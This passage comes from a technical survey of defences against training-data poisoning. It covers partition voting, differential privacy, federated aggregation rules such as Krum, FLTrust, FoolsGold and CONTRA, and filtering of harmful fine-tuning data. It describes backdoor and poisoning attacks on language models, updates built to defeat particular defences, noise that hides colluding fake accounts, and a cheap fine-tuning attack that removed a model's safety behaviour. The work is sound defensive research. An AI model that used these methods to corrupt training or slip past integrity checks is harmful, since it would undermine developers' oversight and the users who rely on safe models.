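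Grouping by contributor doesn't fully protect the running example either, because it has ten malicious contributors. If they were assigned to the 25 groups at random, they would occupy about eight groups, and the chance that they would occupy six or fewer is about 3%. A vote of 23 to 2 would withstand all ten, even if each were in a different group. An attacker could also open more accounts until they occupied enough groups to change the result, so the guarantee is only as good as the developer's protection against fake accounts.

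### What the vote costs

Using more groups raises the number of corrupted groups that a vote could withstand, up to a maximum of half of them. But it also leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects while grouping by record:

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one group's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
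| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A change means adding or removing one record, so altering a record counts as two. The method works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs, it loses a lot of accuracy in exchange for protection against nine changes in a dataset of 50,000. Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection, because the models became too weak for their predictions to agree.

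Training every model on all the images, but only its own group's labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 90.9% with 50 groups. With 1,000 groups, accuracy was still 89.0%, and half the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. However, the proof covers only attackers who change labels. An attacker who can also change images can affect every model, since they all train on those images. Dawson and colleagues' design has the same gap, so its good results against triggers are experimental and not guaranteed.

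It may be hard to improve much on Deep Partition Aggregation by changing how the models vote. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, the method's protection is already within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as its models need as little data as possible to learn.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether poison should be spread evenly over the groups. They estimate each record's risk and use it to choose the record's group, without discarding any records. In their tests on two-class tabular data with some flipped labels, this was more robust than existing voting methods, provided that the training set was already robust enough. It worked with a moderate number of models, whereas some defences with formal guarantees need more than 1,000. But a record's risk depends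 on the rest of the dataset, so one poisoned record could move other records between groups. Levine and Feizi rule this out in their proof by making a record's group depend only on the record itself.

### Grouping by time of arrival

When a developer can't tell real contributors from fake accounts, a record's date may be more reliable than its contributor's name. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi measure an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned records. They assume that an attacker can't give a record a date from outside the period of the attack.

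This defence suits a developer who collects data continuously. Each month, the developer trains a new model on the latest data, then takes a vote among the most recent models, say 24 of them. An attack that began six months ago can have corrupted only the newest six. If the other 18 vote 13 to 5 for one answer, that answer wins even if all six corrupted models vote for the runner-up. This holds regardless of how many records the attacker sent or how many accounts they used.

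Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or against attacks at any time that lasted up to 6–9 months. Even without an attack, the task was hard enough that a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time. The vote was almost as accurate.

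Training takes little extra compute, because many developers already retrain regularly and can keep the old models. Running the models can also take little compute. In this test, the models shared one large network that turned each headline into numbers, and only a small final layer differed from month to month.

The method is weak against a patient attacker, who can corrupt every model in the vote by sending a few bad records every month for two years. For web data, the developer should use the date of the download rather than the date of the link, because in split-view poisoning the image is newer than its link. The method also helps little when a developer collects all the data at once.

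### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each record's influence without splitting the data. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training set. The training process must therefore behave almost the same with or without that record, so a poisoned record can't change the model much.

The usual training method limits how far each record can push the model at each step, then adds random noise to hide what remains. Because of the noise, training on the same data can produce many different models, and the guarantee is about their probabilities. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets *X* and *X*′ and any set of outcomes *B*,

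P(*M*(*X*) ∈ *B*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(*M*(*X*′) ∈ *B*) + *δ*.

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give stronger protection. The outcome might be "the model has a backdoor". The definition limits the influence of a single record if neighbouring datasets differ by one record, or the influence of a contributor if they differ by all the data from one contributor.

A limit per record weakens quickly when one person sends many records. If *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.1. Each additional record can multiply it by the same factor again, so *k* records can multiply it by up to *e*^(*kε*). For one contributor's 50 records in the running example, this is *e*⁵, or about 148. If a backdoor had a 0.1% chance of appearing without those records, the guarantee would allow a chance of nearly 15% with them. When *δ* isn't zero, its contribution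 also grows, here by a factor of about 1,400.

If the developer instead sets *ε* = 0.1 for each contributor, one contributor's 50 records together can multiply the probability by at most about 1.1, and the ten malicious contributors together by at most about 2.7. To do this, the developer limits the combined influence of each contributor's records. Getting the same protection from a per-record guarantee would require an *ε* of 0.002 and much more noise.

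These limits can also protect a particular answer, much as votes do. Suppose that 90% of the models trained this way would call a picture a cat and 5% would call it a dog. Corruption can divide the first figure by *e*^(*kε*) and multiply the second by the same amount, so "cat" stays ahead as long as

*e*^(2*kε*) < 0.90/0.05 = 18.

With *ε* = 0.1, this holds for up to 14 records or contributors, depending on which the developer chose to protect. With *ε* = 1, it holds for only one. The developer would also have to train the model many times to estimate the 90% and 5% figures. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* obtains tighter bounds and covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the test image, but its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

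Noise makes the model worse for everyone. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of a question-answering system built on a language model, limiting the size of training updates and adding noise to them cut the average of seven scores from 7.69 to 3.69 with no attack under way. The researchers chose light noise so that training would still work, and they don't regard it as a practical level of differential privacy. Noise strong enough for a meaningful guarantee would presumably have lowered the scores further.

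### When the answer is a piece of text

Models can easily vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but two language models rarely write the same paragraph, so if each writes a full answer, nearly every answer may get only one vote. The models could vote on one token at a time, but changing a token alters the context for every token after it, so a guarantee for one token is useful only if an attacker can't change the tokens before it.

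Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by making all the models agree on each token before any of them continues. The passage is then only as safe as its least safe token. They also distinguish stability, which means that an attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, which means that an attacker can't turn it into a particular harmful text. Validity is often the more useful guarantee because many changes of wording are harmless.

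The largest test used 50,000 examples of a language model choosing among software tools. These were split into 500 groups of 100, and a separate one-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. This is almost the highest number possible with 500 votes. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

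Ghitu and Wicker counted records, but the running example's 1,000 contributors could be split among the same 500 groups, with each group holding all the data from two people. If the votes were just as lopsided under this grouping, the median answer would withstand nearly 250 malicious contributors. The votes might well be less lopsided, because two people's records are less varied than 100 records drawn from all contributors.

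The main drawback is that the system is slow. Running 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay, at considerable expense. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Longer text is much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 groups. With ordinary voting, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens against one changed record, and at most half a token against nine. Guarantees against a particular harmful answer covered more tokens, with 20 to 25 protected against one changed record and eight or nine protected against nine changed records.

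Real attacks may do much less damage than the worst case allows. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. The highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. That much poisoned data would almost certainly reach all 20 groups, so the guarantee did not apply and only the experiments support the improvement.

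### Learning only what the sources agree on

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use many models only during training, so they don't all have to be run afterwards. Their method is close to a language-model version of Dawson and colleagues' design, for a developer who buys data for the same task from several suppliers. They point out that guarantees limited to a certain number of corrupted records don't fit this situation, because a bad supplier may corrupt everything it sends.

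They first fine-tune one model, called a teacher, on each supplier's data. The teachers then write new answers to all the training prompts together, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible token *v* gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it,

*s*(*v*) = min *πᵢ*(*v*),

where *πᵢ*(*v*) is the probability from teacher *i*. The program rescales these scores to add up to 1 and picks the next token from them. Finally, the developer trains a fresh copy of the original model on the new answers and discards the teachers.

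Taking the minimum of the teachers' probabilities gives every supplier a veto. If one teacher gives a token a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, the token's score is 1% before rescaling. An average would be 45.5%, so one bad supplier could still have a large effect. Narang and colleagues show that a common way of keeping a model close to several others also amounts to averaging, so it provides no veto.

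In one test, two suppliers' datasets both trained the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also trained it to begin with a different odd word. In another, lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal gave the model an unwanted liking for pandas or eagles. Record filters are likely to miss this kind of poison. In a third, the aim was to keep the ability to recognise what a user is asking for and remove a tendency to give bad medical advice. The method suppressed the unwanted behaviour in all three tests while keeping the shared skill, and the final model behaved much like the teachers voting together. These results are experimental and are not backed by a proof.

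The method works only if more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Malicious suppliers could break this condition by working together, and honest suppliers could break it without intending to. For example, if two companies generate their data with the same language model, they may pass on the same fault, and the teachers would then agree on it.

A strict veto also removes useful knowledge that comes from only one supplier. If a single hospital has records of a rare disease, the other teachers will not have learned about it and will block what that hospital's teacher has learned. Narang and colleagues propose a looser rule that accepts a behaviour when only some of the teachers support it, but this rule still could not distinguish a single hospital's knowledge from a single attacker's backdoor.

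## Checking contributors in federated learning

The defences described so far need access to the records. In federated learning, the server receives only model updates, so it has to use those to check each contributor.

### What the server sees in one round

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) divides a training round into three steps. First, the server sends the current model to all clients or a random subset. Each client then trains its copy on its own data and computes its update, which is the new parameters minus the old ones. Finally, the server combines the updates and adds the result to the model. Training often takes thousands of rounds.

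The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging, computes

*g* = Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) *gᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is the update from client *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of records that client holds, and *N* is the total for all clients. The server can't verify *nᵢ*, so an attacker can gain influence by copying a dataset several times, as Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out.

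A client's update combines the effects of all the records it trained on. The server can't separate these effects, so it can evaluate clients but not individual records. In the running example, the server would receive up to 1,000 updates per round but none of the 50,000 records.

A client can still score its own records before training. This could help an honest hospital find mislabelled scans, but a malicious client can skip the check. It can also write its update directly instead of poisoning records, which gives it more freedom because training on poisoned records can produce only certain updates.

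Fung and colleagues show how few malicious clients an attack may need. They trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held all the images of one digit. They then added one or two malicious clients whose images of 1s had the label 7:

| | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
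| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of 1s read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

Two attackers were enough because only one honest client held any 1s. The attackers would have needed more accounts if every honest client had held some. The other eight or nine honest clients gave no protection, so someone who judges a model's safety by the number of honest clients can greatly overestimate it.

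### Replacing the average

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a server adding up updates with fixed weights can't tolerate even one Byzantine client. Whatever the others send, that client can choose an update that brings the total to any value.

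The simplest remedy is norm-bounding. An update is a list of numbers, so it has a length, ‖*gᵢ*‖, and a direction. If the length exceeds a limit *τ*, the server multiplies the update by *τ*/‖*gᵢ*‖, which shortens it to *τ* without changing its direction. The server then averages the updates as usual.

Other rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values and averages the rest.

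Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most *f* malicious clients out of *n*, it gives each update the score

*sᵢ* = Σ ‖*gᵢ* − *gⱼ*‖²,

where the sum runs over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *gᵢ*. The update with the lowest score becomes the combined update, and the server discards all the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates, so it wastes less of the honest clients' work.

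FLTrust relies on a trusted set. In every round, the server trains its own copy of the model on this set, which gives it a reference update *g*₀. It then gives each client the weight

*tᵢ* = max(0, cos(*gᵢ*, *g*₀)),

where the cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Clients that pull away from the reference therefore get no weight. The server also rescales every update to the length of *g*₀, so the combined update is

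*g* = (1/Σ *tⱼ*) Σ *tᵢ* (‖*g*₀‖/‖*gᵢ*‖) *gᵢ*.

Suppose that a model has only two parameters and that four honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with an average of (2, 2). A fifth client is malicious. It might send a huge update in the wrong direction, (−20, −10), or a modest one that is merely too small, (1.2, 1.2). The server expects one attacker, sets the length limit for norm-bounding at 3, and gets (2, 1) from its trusted set:

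| Rule | Combined update after the huge attack | Combined update after the modest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2.40, −0.40) | (1.84, 1.84) |
| Norm-bounding | (0.89, 1.16) | (1.66, 1.66) |
| Median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 1.67) | (1.73, 1.73) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| FLTrust | (1.57, 1.51) | (1.57, 1.53) |

The huge attack reverses the plain average, but every other rule keeps the model moving in roughly the right direction. Krum easily rejects the attacker's update, which scores 1,190. The update (2, 2) scores only 2, because its two nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1. But in the modest attack, the malicious update is close to two honest ones and scores 1.36, while no honest update scores below 1.68. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update and discards the other four, so it does worse here than the plain average.

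### How many attackers each rule tolerates

The median and the trimmed mean can tolerate malicious clients if they make up less than half of the total, so up to 49 out of 100. When most clients are honest, the middle value for each parameter lies within the range of honest values. The trimmed mean also requires the server to set *k* at least as high as the number of attackers, which is unknown.

Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 contributors to tolerate *f* corrupt ones, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), so it tolerates up to 48 corrupt contributors out of 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly changed version of Multi-Krum that tolerates any share below half, the highest possible for rules of this kind.

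These limits cap how far attackers can push the combined update from the honest average, but that distance may be large, so they don't guarantee good results. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof of such a limit for Multi-Krum in its original form, although people had long preferred it to Krum because it worked better. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

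FLTrust has no fixed limit on the number of malicious clients, because it compares clients with the trusted set rather than with one another. Cao and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded however many clients are malicious. However, the proof assumes that the trusted set and every client's data come from the same distribution, and that the training problem has a simple mathematical form with a single best solution, which isn't true of neural networks. In their experiments, FLTrust still worked when 60% of clients were malicious.

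### Attacks built for each rule

Cao and colleagues also tested the rules with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers knew everything about the system, including the honest clients' updates, and some of the attacks were designed for a particular rule. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 90%:

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
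|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| False labels | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Designed for Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Designed for trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

Twenty attackers is well below the number that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are meant to tolerate, yet the attack designed for each of them caused very high error rates. Krum also performed poorly without an attack, because it used only one client's data per round. FLTrust's error rate was never more than two percentage points higher under attack than without one.

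The researchers also tried a backdoor attack in which the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 100 to outweigh everyone else's. The attack success rate was 100% with the plain average, 96% with both the median and the trimmed mean, 7% with Krum and 2% with FLTrust.

FLTrust's trusted set contained just 100 images, few enough for a developer to label by hand. Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce similar data. But in the main tests, the researchers drew the 100 images at random from the same pool as the clients' data, and a set produced by a company's own staff may not resemble its users' data nearly as closely. FLTrust tolerated some mismatch, but not a large one. The trusted set also can't replace the clients' data. On a digit dataset, a model trained on the trusted images alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

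### Comparing clients over many rounds

An attacker who runs many fake accounts usually wants them all to push the model the same way. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, therefore reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too alike. It doesn't need a trusted dataset or an estimate of the number of attackers.

In a single round, even two accounts with the same aim may send rather different updates, because each client trains on a small random batch of its data. The server therefore adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far and compares these totals. For clients *i* and *j*, the similarity is

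*cᵢⱼ* = cos(*Hᵢ*, *Hⱼ*),

where *Hᵢ* is the total for client *i*. Each client's highest similarity to anyone else, *vᵢ*, is its suspicion score. The server then makes an adjustment called pardoning. If client *j* looks more suspicious than client *i*, the server multiplies *cᵢⱼ* by *vᵢ*/*vⱼ*, so that an honest client doesn't suffer for a chance resemblance to an attacker. The client's weight is

*aᵢ* = 1 − max *cᵢⱼ*,

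with the maximum taken over all the other clients. Finally, the server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and applies a function that pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

Suppose two fake accounts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to an honest client. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to about 0.01, which gives it a weight of 0.99, while the fake accounts get 0.05 each. After the last step, the honest client has full weight and the fake accounts have none.

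Unlike the aggregation rules above, FoolsGold works better as the attacker adds accounts, because there are more similar updates to find. It prevented an attack in which 990 fake clients outnumbered ten honest ones. It does worst against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble any other client's. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum that can handle a few outliers.

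Attackers can also make their updates look different from each other. An attacker who wants to send *a*₁ and *a*₂ from two accounts can add random noise *z* to the first and subtract it from the second. The updates *a*₁ + *z* and *a*₂ − *z* may look nothing alike, but their sum is still *a*₁ + *a*₂. The server can make this harder by comparing only the parameters that most affect the model's output, where the noise is more likely to spoil the attack.

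Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 clients, the server must compare 499,500 pairs, and ten times as many clients means about a hundred times as many pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) mentions this computation, and the memory needed to store the updates, as limits on how far FoolsGold can scale.

### CONTRA's tests

FoolsGold was first tested with 10 to 50 honest clients, and every client took part in every round. In *CONTRA*, Awan, Luo and Li tested it under more realistic conditions, with 100 clients and a server that chose ten of them per round. They also varied how evenly the image classes were spread across clients, from almost the same mix for every client to mostly one class per client.

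Their own defence, CONTRA, starts from the same comparison of past updates, but uses the average of a client's *k* highest similarities to other clients rather than only the highest. It also gives each client a reputation score, which starts at 1. The score falls by a fixed step, 0.1 in the image tests, whenever the client's average similarity is above a threshold, and rises by the same step otherwise. The server is more likely to choose clients with high scores for the next round, so suspicious clients get fewer chances to take part, and their updates also get a lower weight.

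In the main tests, between 5% and 50% of the clients were malicious and gave one class of records the label of another. The averages over all these settings were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy, FoolsGold | Accuracy, CONTRA | Attack success, FoolsGold | Attack success, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 77.4% | 82.2% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
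| Loan (records from 50 US states) | 85% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Awan and colleagues correctly say that CONTRA reduces attack success by 70%, but FoolsGold had already brought it down to about 3%. CONTRA's gain of four or five points in accuracy seems more useful. Both defences still reduced accuracy, especially when clients had very different data. With 20% of clients malicious, CONTRA's accuracy on MNIST was 85% when all clients had a similar mix of digits and 73% when most clients had mainly one digit. Some of that gap may come from the uneven data itself, which makes federated training harder even without a defence.

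The difference between the two methods was larger for backdoors. With a third of the clients malicious, the attack success rate on MNIST was 18% for FoolsGold and 2.9% for CONTRA. On the other two datasets, it was below 7% for FoolsGold and below 2% for CONTRA.

CONTRA also struggles against a lone attacker. The attack success rate rose from 1.9% with 20 malicious clients to 8.4% with one, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.2%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered the success rate to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 84.9%. The noise trick that works against FoolsGold may also work against CONTRA, a problem the team left for later work. The extra computation was modest, as 100 rounds took 29 seconds instead of 18.

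### Honest clients who look malicious

A hospital that treats a rare disease will send updates unlike those of other hospitals, and a rule that removes outliers can't distinguish these updates from an attack. In the numerical example, the honest client that sent (3, 3) had the worst Krum score of the four. Norm-bounding shortened that client's update, and the trimmed mean dropped both of the update's values under the huge attack.

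Fake accounts with the same aim may send similar updates and so look normal. Fung and colleagues found that when each honest client held different data, Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept the attackers. Awan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when 10% of clients were malicious. The attack success rate against Multi-Krum was 14% when clients had similar data and 38% when their data was very different. They also tested a method that sorts updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as malicious. On uneven data, the honest and malicious updates overlapped too much for any clustering method to separate them.

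FoolsGold and CONTRA have the opposite problem. They work well when honest clients' data differs, but may penalise those with similar data, such as phones whose owners type much the same things. In one of CONTRA's tests, where clients had nearly identical mixes of digits, choosing 40 clients per round instead of 10 cut accuracy from 83% to 78%, probably because more honest clients resembled one another. Awan and colleagues point out that FLTrust may penalise honest clients whose data differs from the trusted set.

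A developer should therefore know how varied the clients' data is before choosing a rule. Even better rules have limits, because attackers can imitate the differences among honest clients, as they can in the simpler problem that Qiao and Valiant studied.

### A guarantee for each prediction

The rules above limit how far attackers can move the model's parameters, but even a small movement might change some of its answers. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) protects the answers directly by adapting voting among models trained on separate groups. This method suits federated learning well because the data is already divided by contributor.

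The server assigns each client to a group using a number computed from the client's user ID, and each group trains its own model with any federated method. A malicious client can therefore corrupt only one model's vote, whatever updates it sends.

In one test on a digit dataset, 1,000 clients were split into 500 groups, and each group trained a model that voted on the answer. With 100 malicious clients, 81% of the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly. The attackers could change at most 100 votes, and each changed vote could reduce the leading answer's margin by two, so an answer was safe if it led by more than 200 votes. The groups averaged only two clients each, which is enough to learn digits but probably not harder tasks.

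In another version, the server draws each group at random, so a client can belong to several groups. With five clients and groups of three, there are ten possible groups, and the server could train a model for each. With thousands of clients, it has to train models for only a sample of the possible groups and estimate the vote, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Clients can't change their user IDs after registering, so they can't move to another group. But the method still depends on protection against fake accounts, as other voting schemes do.

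### Updates the server cannot read

Updates can reveal private information about the data used to compute them, so many federated systems hide each client's update with secure aggregation. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three clients have the updates 4, 5 and 9. The first and second share the mask 30, the first and third share 50, and the second and third share 10. They send

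4 + 30 + 50 = 84,
5 − 30 + 10 = −15,
9 − 50 − 10 = −51.

The server adds these and gets 18, the correct total, without learning any of the three updates. (Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a masked number reveals nothing.)

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, which protects honest clients but also hides malicious ones. The median, Krum, FLTrust, FoolsGold and CONTRA all require the server to read separate updates, and Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that secure aggregation is off. A developer who uses it cannot judge even individual contributors.

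Some researchers have tried to recover part of the check with cryptography. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sends its masked update with a commitment, which binds the client to one update without revealing it. The client also provides a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden update satisfies a condition, such as having a norm no greater than a set limit. This lets the server enforce norm-bounding on updates it can't read. The proofs grow slowly with the number of parameters, which matters because a model may have millions.

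*EIFFeL* (2021) describes a more general system that lets the developer choose any integrity check and leaves out updates that fail it. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, the system trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without poison, taking 2.4 seconds per round. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds a secure aggregation scheme around Multi-Krum, so it can choose updates by comparing clients with one another.

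These proofs show only that an update meets the stated condition, not that the client trained on real records, that the labels were correct, or that the client trained at all. In the numerical example, the malicious update (1.2, 1.2) is shorter than any of the honest ones, so it would pass every length limit that they pass, and its proof would be valid. *RoFL* reports that norm bounds make federated learning much more robust in practice, but do little against attacks that exploit a model's capacity to memorise.

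### How many clients are malicious in practice

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most of this research exaggerates the threat. Studies of attacks often assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and studies of defences assume up to 50%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

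The team, half of whom worked at Google, propose much lower limits based on surveys and discussions with specialists. They think an attacker could corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices, and could take over the training software on at most 0.01%. For a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000. They estimate a price of $25 per device, so buying them would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of engineers to keep the malicious software working and hidden. A government could afford this, but someone who controlled that many phones could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

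Random selection also protects the model. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in 200 will include an attacker, and honest clients can repair the damage in the rounds between attacks.

The researchers tested attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging and malicious clients at the proposed limits, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when attackers corrupted data and to 82.9% when they wrote updates directly. On a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% and 76.4%, respectively. The paper gives conflicting figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters. In the introduction, directly written updates lowered accuracy by ten points, but in the results they lowered it by about two. Calling plain averaging "highly robust" seems too generous, since the nine-point loss on the shopping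 records would matter to most developers.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the limits reduced accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets. Norm-bounding did about as well as the others and needs little more computation than averaging, whereas the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients per round. But when 0.1% of clients wrote malicious updates over 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by up to five points with norm-bounding and didn't fall with the other two. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how many records each client can use works well against attackers who corrupt data but don't control the software.

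They think projects that link a few dozen banks or hospitals face little risk, because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. Corrupting data had no effect in their tests of this setting, and they think it unlikely that anyone would take over a member's training software. But one dishonest employee might be enough to do that, and one member out of 50 is already 2% of the clients.

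The main disagreement is about fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the developer already has good protection against Sybil attacks, and say that one who doesn't should fix that first. In FLCert, Cao and colleagues assume that an attacker can simulate many smartphones on one powerful computer, which would be far cheaper than buying them. The low limits are plausible for a billion phones with checks on each device, but much less so for a new app with 1,000 users, where ten fake accounts would make up 1%.

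The study's results also don't cover backdoors. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to work against all the honest clients, but few of them may have data relevant to a backdoor's rare trigger. Fung and colleagues' two attackers succeeded for a similar reason, and the limited effect of norm bounds on memorisation attacks is consistent with this.

It is less clear how these defences would work for large language models. The largest network in FoolsGold's tests had 128 million parameters, and the server compared only the final layer. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would produce updates of 14 gigabytes, so keeping one running total for each of 1,000 clients would take 14 terabytes. Clients can greatly reduce this storage by training only a small set of added parameters. A client could also mix a few poisoned examples into a large amount of ordinary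 text, and its update might then point in almost the same direction as an honest client's.

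## Filtering harmful fine-tuning data

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, but further training can weaken this behaviour. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes an experiment in which 10 training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The researchers also warn that customers can compromise safeguards unintentionally.

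Companies that sell fine-tuning check customers' files for harmful fine-tuning data, meaning examples that weaken a model's safety behaviour. Some of the tools also find poisoned data, but the task is different.

### How the task differs from finding poison

Unlike poisoning, harmful fine-tuning can be accidental, so a filter has to catch any data that makes the model less safe, whatever the customer intended. A company that trains a model on its unmoderated customer forum could do as much damage as someone who deliberately writes harmful answers.

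The developer in the running example can compare 1,000 contributors with one another. On a fine-tuning service, one customer often supplies the whole file and then uses the finished model, so the provider has no other contributors to compare them with. The file may also lack a clean majority, which rules out methods that look for an unusual minority.

| | Finding poison | Filtering harmful fine-tuning data |
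|---|---|---|
| What the defender looks for | Records supplied to change the model in a way the attacker chose | Records that weaken safety behaviour, whatever the intention |
| Who supplies the data | Usually many contributors | Often one customer |
| Is most of the data clean? | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Cost of a false alarm | The developer loses clean records or an honest contributor | A customer's job fails, or their model lacks examples it needs |

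False alarms matter more here because some customers need the data that the filter flags. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Ayala (2025) describes a job that failed because the check found violent content in the data. Her organisation was building a classifier and considered those examples essential, since a model needs violent text in its training data to learn to recognise it.

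### Moderation classifiers and language-model judges

The usual filter is a moderation classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The provider runs it on every record and counts the flags. If *c*(*zᵢ*) is the score of record *i*, the provider rejects a file of *n* records when

(1/*n*) Σ **1**[*c*(*zᵢ*) > *τ*] > *ρ*,

where the bracket counts 1 for each record that scores above the threshold *τ*, and *ρ* is the largest share of flagged records that the provider will accept. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of clean records and *ρ* is 1%, most clean files will fail. The provider therefore has to set *ρ* above the classifier's false positive rate, which leaves room for some harmful examples in a large file.

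The classifier should evaluate the prompt and response together. A harmful prompt followed by a refusal is a good training example because it teaches the model to refuse. A filter that checked only the prompts would remove these examples and could make the model less safe. WildGuard, an openly available moderation model, separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

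A provider can also use a language model as a judge. When its policy changes, the provider only has to edit the judge's instructions, whereas a classifier may need more training on new labelled examples. Wildguard and Meta's Llama Guard fall between the two approaches, since both are language models fine-tuned on safety data. Judges can still miss harm that isn't visible in the text, as they did with the disguised poison in *Phantom Transfer*.

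### Scoring records by their influence

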